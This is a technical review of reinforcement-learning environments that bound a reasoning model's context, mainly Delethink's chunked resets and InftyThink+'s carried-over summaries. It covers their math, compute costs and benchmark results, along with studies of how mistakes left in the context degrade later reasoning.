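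The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. This seems right, and it applies to Yuan and Xie's result too. Their state-only Qwen3-4B raised Pass@128 on Futoshiki from 11% to 85%, a real expansion beyond what the model could do after its short warm-up. But with the larger set of supervised examples, all three versions reached 100%, including the action-only one. The limit that the state-only model passed was therefore low, partly because of the short warm-up and the ban on written reasoning. Changing the state clearly made rewards more useful in these puzzles, but the experiment doesn't show that histories cause the limits other researchers have found in mathematics.

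### Mistakes that stay in the context

A small change to an append-only state can have large effects later. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its next token with an RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1. The average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, because the base model continued from each replacement token. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

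If good tokens improve what comes after them, mistakes might make it worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. On each turn it sees one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers wrote histories with a chosen share of wrong answers, then checked whether the model did the next addition correctly, starting from the history's total even if that total was wrong.

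Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of earlier mistakes rose. Models of over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no mistakes, so context length was not their main problem. Even these models got worse when the history contained mistakes. A possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue the pattern of a text, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

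Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models focus on solving the task instead of continuing the pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh. For models that did not reason, removing earlier turns also reduced the problem.

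Reasoning protects a model less from an earlier mistake when that mistake was made on the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 132 difficult science questions, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 57.6% to 34.2% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 47.0% to 16.9%. Stronger models were less affected. Across four sets of competition problems, the effect of one wrong solution on GPT-5's accuracy ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 6.

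Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, the new answers also resembled the wrong solution in structure more than answers written from scratch did. The wrong solutions were in the prompt and often came from another model, so the experiments don't directly measure the effect of a false start within a model's own reasoning, though Cheng and colleagues suggest that this effect could be similar.

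Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, separated the effect of mistakes from the effect of extra text. They paused Qwen3-8B partway through ALFWorld's household tasks and inserted failed actions and their error messages into the history, without changing the household or the number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when they inserted each kind of turn a quarter of the way through the task.

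| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |

Inserting the turns halfway through gave similar results. The failures hurt performance more than the neutral text every time, but with three turns, neutral text alone caused most of the loss. This is the clearest evidence that history itself can hurt performance, since the agent faced the same situation each time. The same experiment is harder to run on a maths problem, because the text is both the history and the work done so far.

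One response is to keep the history and train the agent to make fewer mistakes. Wang and colleagues added an advantage for the share of actions that the environment accepted, calculated separately from the advantage for finishing the task. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 31.2% with ordinary outcome rewards to 41.2%, and the share of the history taken up by failures fell from 8.7% to 2.8%. The agent may also have improved because it wasted fewer actions, so the result does not show how much the cleaner history helped.

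Deleting every mistake could also remove useful information. An agent may learn from an error message that a drawer is locked or that a command needs a different format. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that had already recovered from one error. Without help, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some types of error may be easier to recover from, which would produce the same pattern even if the agents learned nothing from the history. But if they did learn from their earlier mistakes, an environment that deletes old text would have to preserve what they learned while removing the failed attempts.

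## How does an environment that keeps only the last part of the reasoning work?

The simplest way to bound the state is to keep the newest text and delete the rest, whatever it contains. Aghajohari and colleagues built this rule into a training environment called Delethink. It uses the same model, checker and learning algorithm as ordinary RLVR and changes only the transition rule, at a handful of steps in each trace.

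### From one chunk to the next

Delethink has three settings. $C$ is the maximum number of reasoning tokens in the context, $m$ is the number kept after a reset, and $I$ is the maximum number of chunks. The main experiment used $C$ = 8,192, $m$ = 4,096 and $I$ = 5.

The model reads the query and writes up to $C$ tokens. If it finishes its answer within that limit, the trace ends. Otherwise, the environment stops it, discards the context, and builds a new prompt from the query and the last $m$ tokens. The model can then write up to $C - m$ new tokens before the next reset. This repeats until the model finishes or has used all $I$ chunks. A trace that runs out of chunks without an answer gets zero reward.

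The first chunk adds $C$ tokens and each later one adds $C - m$, so the thinking budget is

$$C + (I-1)(C-m).$$

With five chunks, the reasoning limit is 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K tokens, the same as in the append-only runs used for comparison. Aghajohari and colleagues later raised the number of chunks, $I$, to 23, which gives a limit of 8K + 22 × 4K = 96K tokens without increasing the context size.

| Chunk | Tokens carried over | New tokens | Part of the trace in view at the end |
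|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8K | 0 to 8K |
| 2 | 4K | 4K | 4K to 12K |
| 3 | 4K | 4K | 8K to 16K |
| 4 | 4K | 4K | 12K to 20K |
| 5 | 4K | 4K | 16K to 24K |

The one exception to the deletion is the first 100 tokens of the first chunk, which the environment attaches to the query and keeps for the whole trace because they may contain a plan. In the two traces that Aghajohari and colleagues print, though, the opening mostly restates the problem.

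Suppose the model proves at token 3,000 that an unknown number must be even. The first reset deletes that proof. If the model restates the result at token 6,000, the first reset keeps the restatement, but the second deletes it, because only tokens 8,000 to 12,000 are kept. With these settings, the model has to repeat a result in every 4,000-token stretch to keep it available.

The environment doesn't warn the model before a reset or mark the reset afterward. The new prompt is the query, the 100 opening tokens, and then the carryover, which may start in the middle of a sentence. *Reasoning Cache* (2026), which proposes a different method, notes that such a prompt is unlike what a base model saw in training. It also hypothesizes that when a model is stuck on a hard problem, a short carryover is often too little to help it make progress. Both objections concern models used in Delethink without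 being trained there.

### The new transition rule

Let $q$ be the query, including the 100 opening tokens after the first chunk, and let $\oplus$ join two texts. Then

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} q \oplus \text{last}_m(s_t \oplus a_t) & \text{if } a_t \text{ fills the chunk without ending the answer} \\ s_t \oplus a_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The length of the current state determines whether the chunk is full, so the transition is still deterministic. Two traces that differ only in their deleted parts now reach the same state after a reset, but this requires 4,096 consecutive tokens to match, which will almost never happen by chance. The states therefore still almost form a tree, and Delethink gets hardly any of the benefit that Sudoku gets from merging equivalent histories. Any advantage has to come from less computation or from better reasoning in short contexts.

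### How a final reward affects the first chunk

A Delethink trace is a list of chunks $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_L, y_L)$, where $x_l$ is the prompt of chunk $l$ and $y_l$ is the text the model writes there. Resets are deterministic, so they contribute a factor of 1 to the trace's probability, which leaves

$$\log p_\theta(\tau \mid q) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x_l, y_{l,<t}).$$

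The same steps as in the ordinary derivation then give

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ A(\tau) \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x_l, y_{l,<t}) \Big].$$

Each chunk is in effect an ordinary training example with its own prompt and response, so existing software needs few changes. All chunks in a trace share one GRPO advantage. Carried tokens appear twice in the data, first in a response and then in the next prompt, but only the first appearance counts toward the loss.

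For training, Aghajohari and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens generated in the whole trace. If they divided each chunk's part of the sum by that chunk's length, a token in a 500-token final chunk would get eight times the weight of one in a 4,000-token chunk. Dividing by the trace's length avoids this but keeps GRPO's length bias.

The formula has no term for the quality of the carryover, but training can still improve it because the carried-over text affects whether later chunks succeed. Suppose a model finds a useful lemma early in the first chunk, and in 20% of traces it restates the lemma before the reset so that it carries over. The model solves the problem in 60% of those traces and 20% of the others. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28. Before any division by the standard deviation, traces that restate the lemma have an average advantage of 0.60 − 0.28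 = +0.32, and the others have 0.20 − 0.28 = −0.08. The update therefore makes restating more likely, even though the reward comes several chunks later.

In an append-only environment, the lemma would stay in the context even if the model didn't restate it. If the model succeeded 60% of the time either way, restating would have an average advantage of zero. The gradient has the same form in both environments, but the model learns different habits in each.

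This signal is noisy because the tokens that restate the lemma get the same advantage as every other token in the trace. Better estimates of the advantage could help. Delethink works with any estimator, and Aghajohari and colleagues chose GRPO's for simplicity. VinePPO samples several continuations from the same point, which would suit the resets well because each continuation would start from exactly the text kept from the earlier chunk.

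### What the resets save and what they add

Each full chunk needs about $C^2/2$ attention comparisons. In a later chunk, the model first processes the $m$ carried tokens, which takes $m^2/2$ comparisons, and then writes new tokens until the context reaches $C$, which takes the remaining $(C^2 - m^2)/2$. If $m = C/2$, a trace of $SC$ tokens takes $2S - 1$ chunks. The append-only environment therefore needs $S^2/(2S-1)$ times as many comparisons for the same trace.

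| Trace length | Chunks | Comparisons, append-only | Comparisons, Delethink | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 5 | 288 million | 160 million | 1.8 |
| 96,000 | 23 | 4.6 billion | 736 million | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 249 | 500 billion | 8.0 billion | 63 |

Aghajohari and colleagues give the compute needed to lengthen a trace from $n$ to $nS$ tokens as $O(2n^2S)$ in the preprint and $O(4n^2S)$ in the conference version. The count above matches the factor of 2, but both expressions grow linearly with the trace's length.

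The model computed the carried tokens' cached keys and values while attending to text that has since been deleted. Reusing those keys and values could leak information from the deleted text into the next chunk, so the software clears the cache and encodes the carried tokens again. This is fast compared with generating them, because the processor can encode them all at once.

But the carried tokens also pass through the layers outside attention a second time. A 24K trace involves 24K generated tokens and 16K re-encoded ones, so these layers perform 1.67 times as much computation. The ratio approaches 2 for very long traces. Delethink therefore needs more arithmetic than the append-only environment for short traces and less for long ones. For the 1.5B model, Aghajohari and colleagues report a crossover at about 30K tokens and a 17-fold saving at one million tokens.

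These figures depend on which token comparisons are counted. The operation counts used earlier for the same model include only comparisons with earlier tokens, and they give a crossover at about 44K and a saving of about 12-fold at one million tokens. Counting every pair of tokens in the context, including pairs the model masks out, gives about 26K and 20-fold.

A larger carryover also requires more computation, because the model re-encodes $m/(C-m)$ tokens for each new one. With 8K chunks, it re-encodes one seventh of a token per new token when $m$ is 1K and seven when $m$ is 7K. For a total budget of about 44K tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues needed six chunks with the smaller carryover and 37 with the larger.

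### How much time it saves

With the 24K budget, Aghajohari and colleagues measured the following times per training step on eight H100s.

| | Append-only | Delethink |
|---|---|---|
| Generating traces | 170 s | 130 s |
| Updating the model | 70 s | 80 s |
| Whole step | 248.5 s | 215 s |

Generation is faster because the cache is about 70% smaller, but the update is slower because of the double processing. Overall, Delethink takes 13% less time per step, a modest saving of about 74 H100-hours over the 1,000 training steps.

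The saving is larger for much longer traces, where the estimate mentioned earlier is 7 H100-months compared with 27. The preprint gives the average trace length for this comparison as both 94K and 96K tokens, and the conference version gives 96K, but the difference hardly affects the result.

More importantly, the estimate assumes much longer traces than Delethink produced in practice. The run with 23 chunks allowed up to 96K tokens, but the trained model averaged 36K on AIME 2024 and 42K on AIME 2025. At those lengths, the saving would be well below fourfold.

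Fewer operations explain only part of the estimated time saving. At 96K tokens, the append-only environment needs about 1.6 times as many operations by the first way of counting and 2.3 times as many by the second, but its estimated time is 3.9 times as long. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because a larger cache slows generation.

### The contrast with sliding-window attention

Sliding-window attention also limits how much text a model works from, but by changing the model. Each token attends only to the previous $w$ tokens. In the plain version, later tokens can no longer attend to the prompt once the window moves past it. Streaming attention avoids this by keeping the prompt visible while the window moves over the rest.

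Neither version has a reset, so information can remain available after the text it came from has left the window. When the model processes a token, it mixes in information from the tokens in the window, and later tokens can pick up that information from it. In theory, each layer can extend the model's reach by one window, so a 28-layer model with a 4,000-token window could use text from 112,000 tokens earlier. MIT Han Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is on the order of one window, regardless of the number of layers. Information becomes diluted as it passes from token to token, and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make the influence of distant tokens decay exponentially.

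Delethink carries only text, not internal representations, from one chunk to the next. Suppose the query is A B, the first chunk adds C D E F, and the environment keeps E F. The model then reads A B E F in a fresh pass and continues with G H. It computes new internal representations of E and F without access to C and D, so a fact stated in C survives only if the words in E or F express it.

Delethink and sliding-window attention are compatible, since a model with sliding-window attention can work inside each Delethink chunk. Aghajohari and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which the state is the cache and the environment keeps it at a fixed size. They know of no implementation of this approach, which would need new low-level software for both training and generation.

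### The missing chunk count

Delethink's prompts leave out how many chunks remain, although the reward depends on this number. The sample code counts the chunks but never passes the count to the model. This seems to make the state incomplete, an inference from the algorithm that Aghajohari and colleagues do not make themselves.

Suppose that after a reset the model has a draft answer with a 50% chance of being right. Checking it would raise the chance to 80% but take one more chunk after this one. If this is the last chunk, a model that starts checking would run out of tokens and score zero. If the model has another chunk half the time, and its input looks the same either way, it scores 0.5 on average by always answering now and 0.4 by always checking. A model given the number of chunks left would check only when it had time and would score 0.65 on average.

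Pardo and colleagues tested a similar choice with a simulated car stuck in slow traffic. The car can wait safely in the queue or overtake, which is faster but risks a crash. Agents that were given the remaining time learned to adjust how often they overtook as it ran out, while the others learned fixed strategies that varied with the random seed. These agents used PPO, whose critic can make the problem worse by learning inconsistent values for states that look the same. GRPO avoids that error because it has no critic and uses only final rewards, but it still cannot teach a model to act on a number that isn't in its input.

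The conference version of the Delethink paper says that training "induces budget awareness". Aghajohari and colleagues explain that a model new to Delethink may stop too early or too late because it does not know the maximum number of chunks. Training gives no reward to traces that exceed this maximum. Over time, successful traces got longer, while overlong failed traces got shorter. A model can learn this general tendency without a count of the chunks.

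In an append-only environment, the length of the text shows how many tokens have been used, and models seem to learn the limit. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a fixed cap of 4K tokens and gave zero reward to attempts that reached the cap without an answer. When they allowed 64K tokens on AIME problems, the trained model used an average of 4,970, while the original used 27,320. The trained model was 34.8 percentage points more accurate than the original at 4K, but 30.2 points less accurate at 64K.

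The missing count may therefore have a benefit. Under Delethink the context never grows much beyond 8K, so its length does not show how close the trace is to its total budget. This could help explain why Delethink-trained models keep using extra chunks when the limit rises. In a related test, Aghajohari and colleagues took a model trained in the append-only environment with a 24K limit and ran it in chunks. With 8K chunks it made good use of tokens beyond its training limit, but with 16K chunks it no longer did. They suggest that short contexts give the model an "infinite budget illusion".

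The model's inability to tell how long it has been reasoning is probably only part of the explanation. Zavidnyi and colleagues also made their trained model continue past its answer by replacing the answer with the word "Wait". The extra tokens did not improve its accuracy on AIME, so training had changed more than when the model stopped.

An environment can easily give the model a count. For example, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a prompt stating that the agent will see, after every step, how many tokens it has left and how many its last step used. Delethink would have to include such a count during training, since Zavidnyi and colleagues report that models not trained on budget cues largely ignore them. A model could also keep its own tally of resets in the text it carries over, because the break between the 100 opening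 tokens and the carryover shows that a reset has happened. But it would have to write such a tally by chance before rewards could reinforce the habit.

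## What did models learn when only the last part was kept?

Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill 1.5B, the small DeepSeek model from the estimates above, in two separate runs, one with Delethink's resets and one in the append-only environment. Both runs had a thinking budget of 24K tokens. The training set, DeepScaleR, contains about 40,000 competition maths problems with checkable answers. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight traces per problem, which makes about three passes through the set and a million traces. They tuned the training settings for the append-only run and reused them for Delethink, so any benefit from tuning probably went to the append-only run.

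### Accuracy with equal budgets

Three of the tests were the maths competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The other two covered subjects outside the training set. GPQA-Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems.

The Delethink model scored higher than the append-only model on all three maths tests, and matched or slightly beat it on the other two tests. *More Affordable Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports AIME 2025 scores of 31% for the Delethink model and 29% for the append-only model.

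Two points on a 30-problem test is about 0.6 of a problem, so noise matters here. If a model has average accuracy $p$ on $Q$ problems and answers each one $k$ times, Aghajohari and colleagues approximate the sampling variance of its score as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Qk}.$$

At 30% accuracy with 16 answers per problem, this gives a standard error of about 2.1 points, as large as the gap. Aghajohari and colleagues instead averaged over 128 answers and report standard deviations below 0.4 points. This accounts for variation from sampling a finished model's answers, but not for variation between training runs or from which 30 problems the exam contained. In the abstract of the conference version, they claim "the same benchmark performance" for the two methods, which fits this evidence better than the preprint's claim that Delethink does better.

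They also picked each run's best checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score. This inflates both runs' AIME 2024 results, so AIME 2025 is the less biased test.

A third run, append-only with a limit of 8K tokens, is a useful control because its model also never reads more than 8K tokens of its own reasoning. It scored 5.5 points below Delethink, so the reasoning after the first reset must help. But this does not show that the model used the text it carried over, because a model that started from scratch at each reset would also get more chances to finish. A run with resets and no carryover would measure the effect of those extra chances, but the smallest carryover that Aghajohari and colleagues tried was 1K tokens.

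### Accuracy beyond the training limit

After training, Aghajohari and colleagues let the models reason for up to 128K tokens. *More Affordable Reasoning* reports that accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 31% to 35% for the Delethink model and from 29% to 30% for the append-only model. The append-only model trained with 8K tokens levelled off near that limit.

To draw these curves, they cut each trace at the budget in question. The score at budget $B$ is therefore the share of traces that have reached a correct answer by then. If $L$ is the length of a trace,

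$$A(B) = P(\text{correct and } L \le B),$$

and raising the budget from $B_1$ to $B_2$ adds

$$A(B_2) - A(B_1) = P(\text{correct and } B_1 < L \le B_2).$$

If 10% of traces end between 24K and 128K tokens and 40% of those are correct, accuracy rises by 4 points. If only 1% end in that range, accuracy can rise by at most 1 point, however good the reasoning is. A flat curve may therefore mean that the model has stopped writing, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would reason if it continued. The append-only run rewarded stopping by 24K. Delethink training had the same limit, but its model still produced correct answers well past it.

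Some problems seem to be solvable only with long traces. Aghajohari and colleagues plotted average trace length against accuracy for each AIME 2025 problem, using 128 answers per problem. The model rarely solved three of the problems with short traces but solved them reliably with much longer Delethink traces. In the main text, they cite this plot as evidence that the trained model solves some problems only after up to 140K tokens. But the appendix gives a limit of 128K, and the plot's caption names the model as R1-Distill 1.5B, apparently before reinforcement learning. If so, the plot is better evidence for the effect of resets than of training with them.

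They also trained the 24K Delethink model for 150 more steps with a budget of 96K tokens. The new model reached 49% on AIME 2024, with traces averaging 36K tokens. It matched or beat the 24K model even when that model could use 128K tokens, so the extra training did more than a larger budget alone. But they switched to OpenMath, a harder set of problems, when they raised the budget, so the gain may come from either change. There is also no append-only run of this length to compare it with.

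### How much did training with resets add?

The R1-Distill models could already reason through resets before any reinforcement learning in that environment and without instructions about it. The table gives their accuracy in percent, as reported in the preprint.

| Model | Setting | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | No resets | 29.3 | 23.6 | 33.9 | 19.2 |
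| 1.5B | Resets | 37.2 | 29.5 | 34.6 | 19.9 |
| 7B | No resets | 54.4 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 37.9 |
| 7B | Resets | 64.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 |
| 14B | No resets | 68.9 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| 14B | Resets | 71.8 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

The compute budgets were probably unequal. Aghajohari and colleagues describe them as the same in the text, but write in the caption that each method used its "native scaling protocol". In the conference version, they report that extending the 1.5B model's thinking to 128K tokens with resets raised its AIME 2024 score by 9 points, close to the gain in the table. The runs without resets had 32K tokens. At equal budgets, reasoning in 8K chunks roughly matched ordinary reasoning until ordinary reasoning levelled off. Deleting old text did little harm to these models, and most of the gain came from reasoning for longer.

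The gains are large on AIME for the two smaller models and small nearly everywhere else. Traces on GPQA-Diamond are shorter, so resets have fewer chances to help. But traces on LiveCodeBench are long, and the 1.5B model gained only 0.7 points there, so extra length does not help on every kind of problem. The smaller differences are also unreliable. The conference version lists the 14B model's GPQA-Diamond score without resets as 59.1% instead of 55.6%, which turns a gain of 1.9 points into a loss of 1.6.

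Resets also helped the model trained in the append-only environment. When Aghajohari and colleagues ran it with 8K chunks, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by nearly 4 points with no further training. This roughly separates the effect of training with resets from the effect of using them at test time.

| R1-Distill 1.5B on AIME 2025 | Without resets | With 8K chunks and a large budget |
|---|---|---|
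| Before reinforcement learning | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| After append-only training | 30% | about 33% |
| After Delethink training | not reported | 35% |

The 33% is an estimate, made by adding the gain of nearly 4 points to the append-only model's 29% at 24K. The numbers come from different evaluations, and some were read from charts, so a difference of one point means little. Using resets raised the score of both models that had never trained with them. When both trained models use resets, the one that trained with them leads by only about 2 points. Most of Delethink's 5-point lead at 128K therefore seems to come from how the model runs at test time. A developer with an existing append-only model could get much of that benefit without retraining it, although training with resets takes less compute when traces are long.

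### Larger models and independent tests

Aghajohari and colleagues did not have the compute to train larger models, so they ran two existing ones with resets, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. With 16K chunks, Qwen3 matched or exceeded its ordinary scores and GPT-OSS nearly matched its own. With 8K chunks, both scored below their ordinary results. In VentureBeat's *New Markovian thinking technique unlocks a path to million token AI*, co-author Amirhossein Kazemnejad describes models run this way without further training as competitive with ordinary reasoning on the tasks they tested. For these two models, that description fits the 16K results better than the 8K results.

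They also checked whether resets changed which problems the models could solve, counting a problem as solved if the most common answer was correct. GPT-OSS solved one more problem on each AIME without resets, and 161 GPQA-Diamond questions with resets against 159 without. Qwen3 solved the same number of GPQA-Diamond questions in both settings, but not all the same ones. In the conference version, it solved 121 questions in both settings and another 18 in each setting alone. Two separate batches of answers without resets would also disagree on some questions. Without knowing how many, it is unclear whether resets make a model better at some questions and worse at others or the difference is due to chance.

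*Reasoning Cache* reported less favourable results from an independent test of Delethink's resets. It used them on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with no extra training, as a baseline for its own method, which carries over summaries. Accuracy with resets tended to level off as the budget grew, and was lower than with summaries at every budget. The researchers did not try 16K chunks because the model nearly always finished its answer within that length, so resets would rarely happen and a larger budget would make little difference.

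No one seems to have published a repeat of the training comparison on a larger model. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns ZAYA1-8B, a Zyphra model with 8 billion parameters that uses about 0.7 billion of them for each token. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran the model in rounds of up to 8K tokens, carrying the last 4K tokens of each trace into the next round.

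| ZAYA1-8B | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One unbroken trace | 88.3% | 82.7% |
| Rounds, each trace continuing from its own last 4K tokens | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Rounds, each new trace reading the ends of four traces | 86.5% | 80.8% |

Washbourne and colleagues conclude that a short carryover preserves much of the model's reasoning ability. That seems right, but the losses of 6.2 and 7.7 points are larger than the gains in the Delethink comparison. The researchers did not match the token budgets, so some of the loss may come from a shorter total trace rather than from deletion.

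Reading the ends of four traces recovered most of the loss. When each trace could also write up to 40K tokens per round, the scores rose to 91.9% and 89.6%, above those of the unbroken trace. This setup generated about 740,000 tokens per problem across 16 parallel traces. The result shows that a model can benefit from comparing several attempts even when it sees only their endings, but it is not evidence that resets improve a single line of reasoning.

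ZAYA1-8B was trained to work this way, but differently from a Delethink model. Its prompts contained a problem and the ends of several earlier traces, and it was rewarded for the one new solution it wrote. This gave it practice in using carried text, but the reward did not apply to the tokens that had produced that text. Delethink's update covers every chunk, so a model can also learn what to write before a reset. It is unknown whether training on every chunk would recover the 6 to 8 points that ZAYA1-8B lost.

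The untrained results still suggest that 8K chunks help weaker models and hurt stronger ones. The R1-Distill models gained accuracy, while GPT-OSS, Qwen3-30B and ZAYA1-8B lost it. The 1.5B model tends to stop when many more tokens would still help, so it has much to gain from continuing. The stronger models already use long traces well and have more to lose from deletion. Aghajohari and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning would make 8K chunks work for larger models too, but they trained only the 1.5B model, which did well with 8K chunks from the start.

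### Why might resets help?

The best-supported explanation is the one raised earlier, that short contexts hide the length of the trace, so the model stops later. This would explain why the append-only model levels off near 24K but improves again when it runs with resets. It is also consistent with the untrained 1.5B model improving for longer with 4K chunks than with 8K chunks.

Aghajohari and colleagues report the results for 16K chunks inconsistently. In the text, they write that the append-only model's gain disappears at that size, but in the figure caption, they write that accuracy keeps rising with both 8K and 16K chunks, and that 8K gives the larger gain. Both versions of the paper contain this mismatch. If the caption is right, a longer context weakens the effect without removing it. That would still fit the explanation, since a model trained to finish by 24K could become gradually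 more likely to stop as its context grows.

Making a model reason for longer is not enough by itself, because the model can waste the extra tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues also tried budget forcing, which replaces an answer with "Wait", as Zavidnyi and colleagues did. This lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.3% to 24.6%. On one geometry problem, the model found the correct answer, 113, and reached it again after two forced continuations. After a third, it reconsidered steps it had already settled and answered 15. A reset interrupts only unfinished reasoning, so it does not push a model to reconsider an answer it has already given. This could explain why extra tokens help with resets but do harm with budget forcing.

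Aghajohari and colleagues also suggest that models reason better in short contexts because they mostly see short texts in pretraining. *More Affordable Reasoning* raises the same possibility and notes that pretraining for Llama 3 models started with examples of 8,000 tokens. If this were the main cause, resets should help even when both methods write the same number of tokens. But with the untrained R1-Distill models, 8K chunks only matched ordinary reasoning at equal budgets, and the trained Delethink model led at 24K by only 2 points on AIME 2025. Qwen3-30B did better with 16K chunks than with 8K ones, though it has a native context window of 256K and may have learned to use longer contexts.

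Another possibility is that training teaches the model to restate its progress before old text disappears. Aghajohari and colleagues say the model learns to write a state near the end of each chunk that is sufficient to continue. Yuan and Xie repeat this as a finding, and *InftyThink+* (2026), a paper on carrying over summaries, describes the resets as preserving essential information. But the environment keeps the last tokens whether or not they are essential, and Aghajohari and colleagues do not report how often models restate results before and after training. In one of the two traces they print, the model gets confused, steps back, and expands the problem's equation again until it reaches a line much like one it already had. That looks more like starting over from the prompt than using a saved result.

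The untrained model already performed well with resets, so whatever it wrote near the end of a chunk was usually enough to continue from. A learned habit of better carryover can therefore explain, at most, roughly the 2-point lead over the append-only model with resets, and part of that lead may be noise.

Deletion might also help by removing mistakes. The experiments with wrong solutions in the prompt showed that a model often does worse when it can see a failed attempt. A reset deletes both false starts and useful work, so its net effect could depend on how much of each it deletes. Aghajohari and colleagues did not test this.

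Several experiments could separate these explanations. A developer could train the model with a running token count in each new prompt. Most of the gain should disappear if resets help mainly by hiding the length of the trace, but it should remain if short contexts or the removal of mistakes matter more. To test the removal of mistakes, the developer could pause traces at the same length, sort them by whether the older text contains an error, and continue each one with and without the older text.

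Swapping the carryovers would test whether training taught the model to write text that is easier to continue from. The untrained model would continue from the Delethink-trained model's text and, separately, from its own text at the same point in the same problem. If training had this effect, the untrained model should solve more problems from the trained model's text. But the trained model may also have made more progress by then, so a fair test would compare only traces that had reached the same intermediate results.

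## What changes when the model writes a summary instead?

Delethink keeps the last 4,000 tokens of a chunk whether or not they contain anything useful. The model could instead write a summary of what it will need before the environment deletes the rest. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this and also lets it choose when to stop and write the summary.

### How a round works

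The model reads the query and reasons about it. If it reaches an answer, it writes the answer and the trace ends. Otherwise it writes a summary between two markers. The environment extracts the summary and starts a new round from a prompt that contains only the query and that summary. Each summary replaces the one before it, so a result from the first round is available in the fourth only if the model includes it in all three summaries in between.

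Let $q$ be the query and let $\sigma$ pick out the text of the newest summary. The transition rule is then

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} q \oplus \sigma(s_t \oplus a_t) & \text{if } a_t \text{ closes a summary} \\ s_t \oplus a_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In Delethink, a reset happens when the chunk is full, but here it happens when the model writes a particular token. The timing of resets is therefore part of the policy, and rewards can change it. Training limits each round to 10,240 tokens and each trace to five rounds. If a round ends with neither a summary nor an answer, the trace ends and gets no reward.

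Carrying over a summary also takes less computation than keeping 4,000 raw tokens. The table compares the computation needed for 24,000 tokens of reasoning, assuming rounds of 6,000 tokens and summaries of 1,000.

| | Delethink | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks or rounds | 5 | 4 |
| Tokens generated | 24,000 | 27,000 |
| Carried tokens encoded again | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Attention comparisons | 160 million | 113 million |

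The 3,000 summary tokens are slower to produce than their number suggests, because the model has to generate them one at a time.

### Why training starts with examples

R1-Distill 1.5B could continue from its own last tokens without practice, but continuing from a summary is harder for it. The original *InftyThink* (2025), which used only supervised training, tested whether prompting is enough. The researchers stopped a fine-tuned R1-Distill 1.5B every 4,000 tokens, had a model summarise the reasoning so far, and told R1-Distill to continue from the summary. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 34.69% without interruptions to 26.76% when R1-Distill wrote the summaries and 31.88% when the much larger Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. A version trained on examples with summaries scored 35.54%. Better summaries recovered only part of the loss, so the model probably needed practice in reading them too.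 On AIME 2024, however, prompting helped slightly with two of the three summarisers and hurt with the third.

Prompting alone works better with models that follow instructions well. In *Reasoning Cache*, it greatly helped Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The gains were smaller with the specialised reasoning version of the same model, which sometimes omitted important details from its summaries and sometimes ignored the summaries when it continued.

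Yan and colleagues therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning. They take ordinary reasoning traces from OpenThoughts, a public collection, and cut them into segments, adding paragraphs to each segment until the next one would push it past 6,000 tokens. For each segment, another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, writes a summary of at most 1,000 tokens from that segment and the previous summary. A trace with four segments becomes four training examples. In the third, the model being trained sees the query and the second summary, and learns to write the third segment and the third summary.

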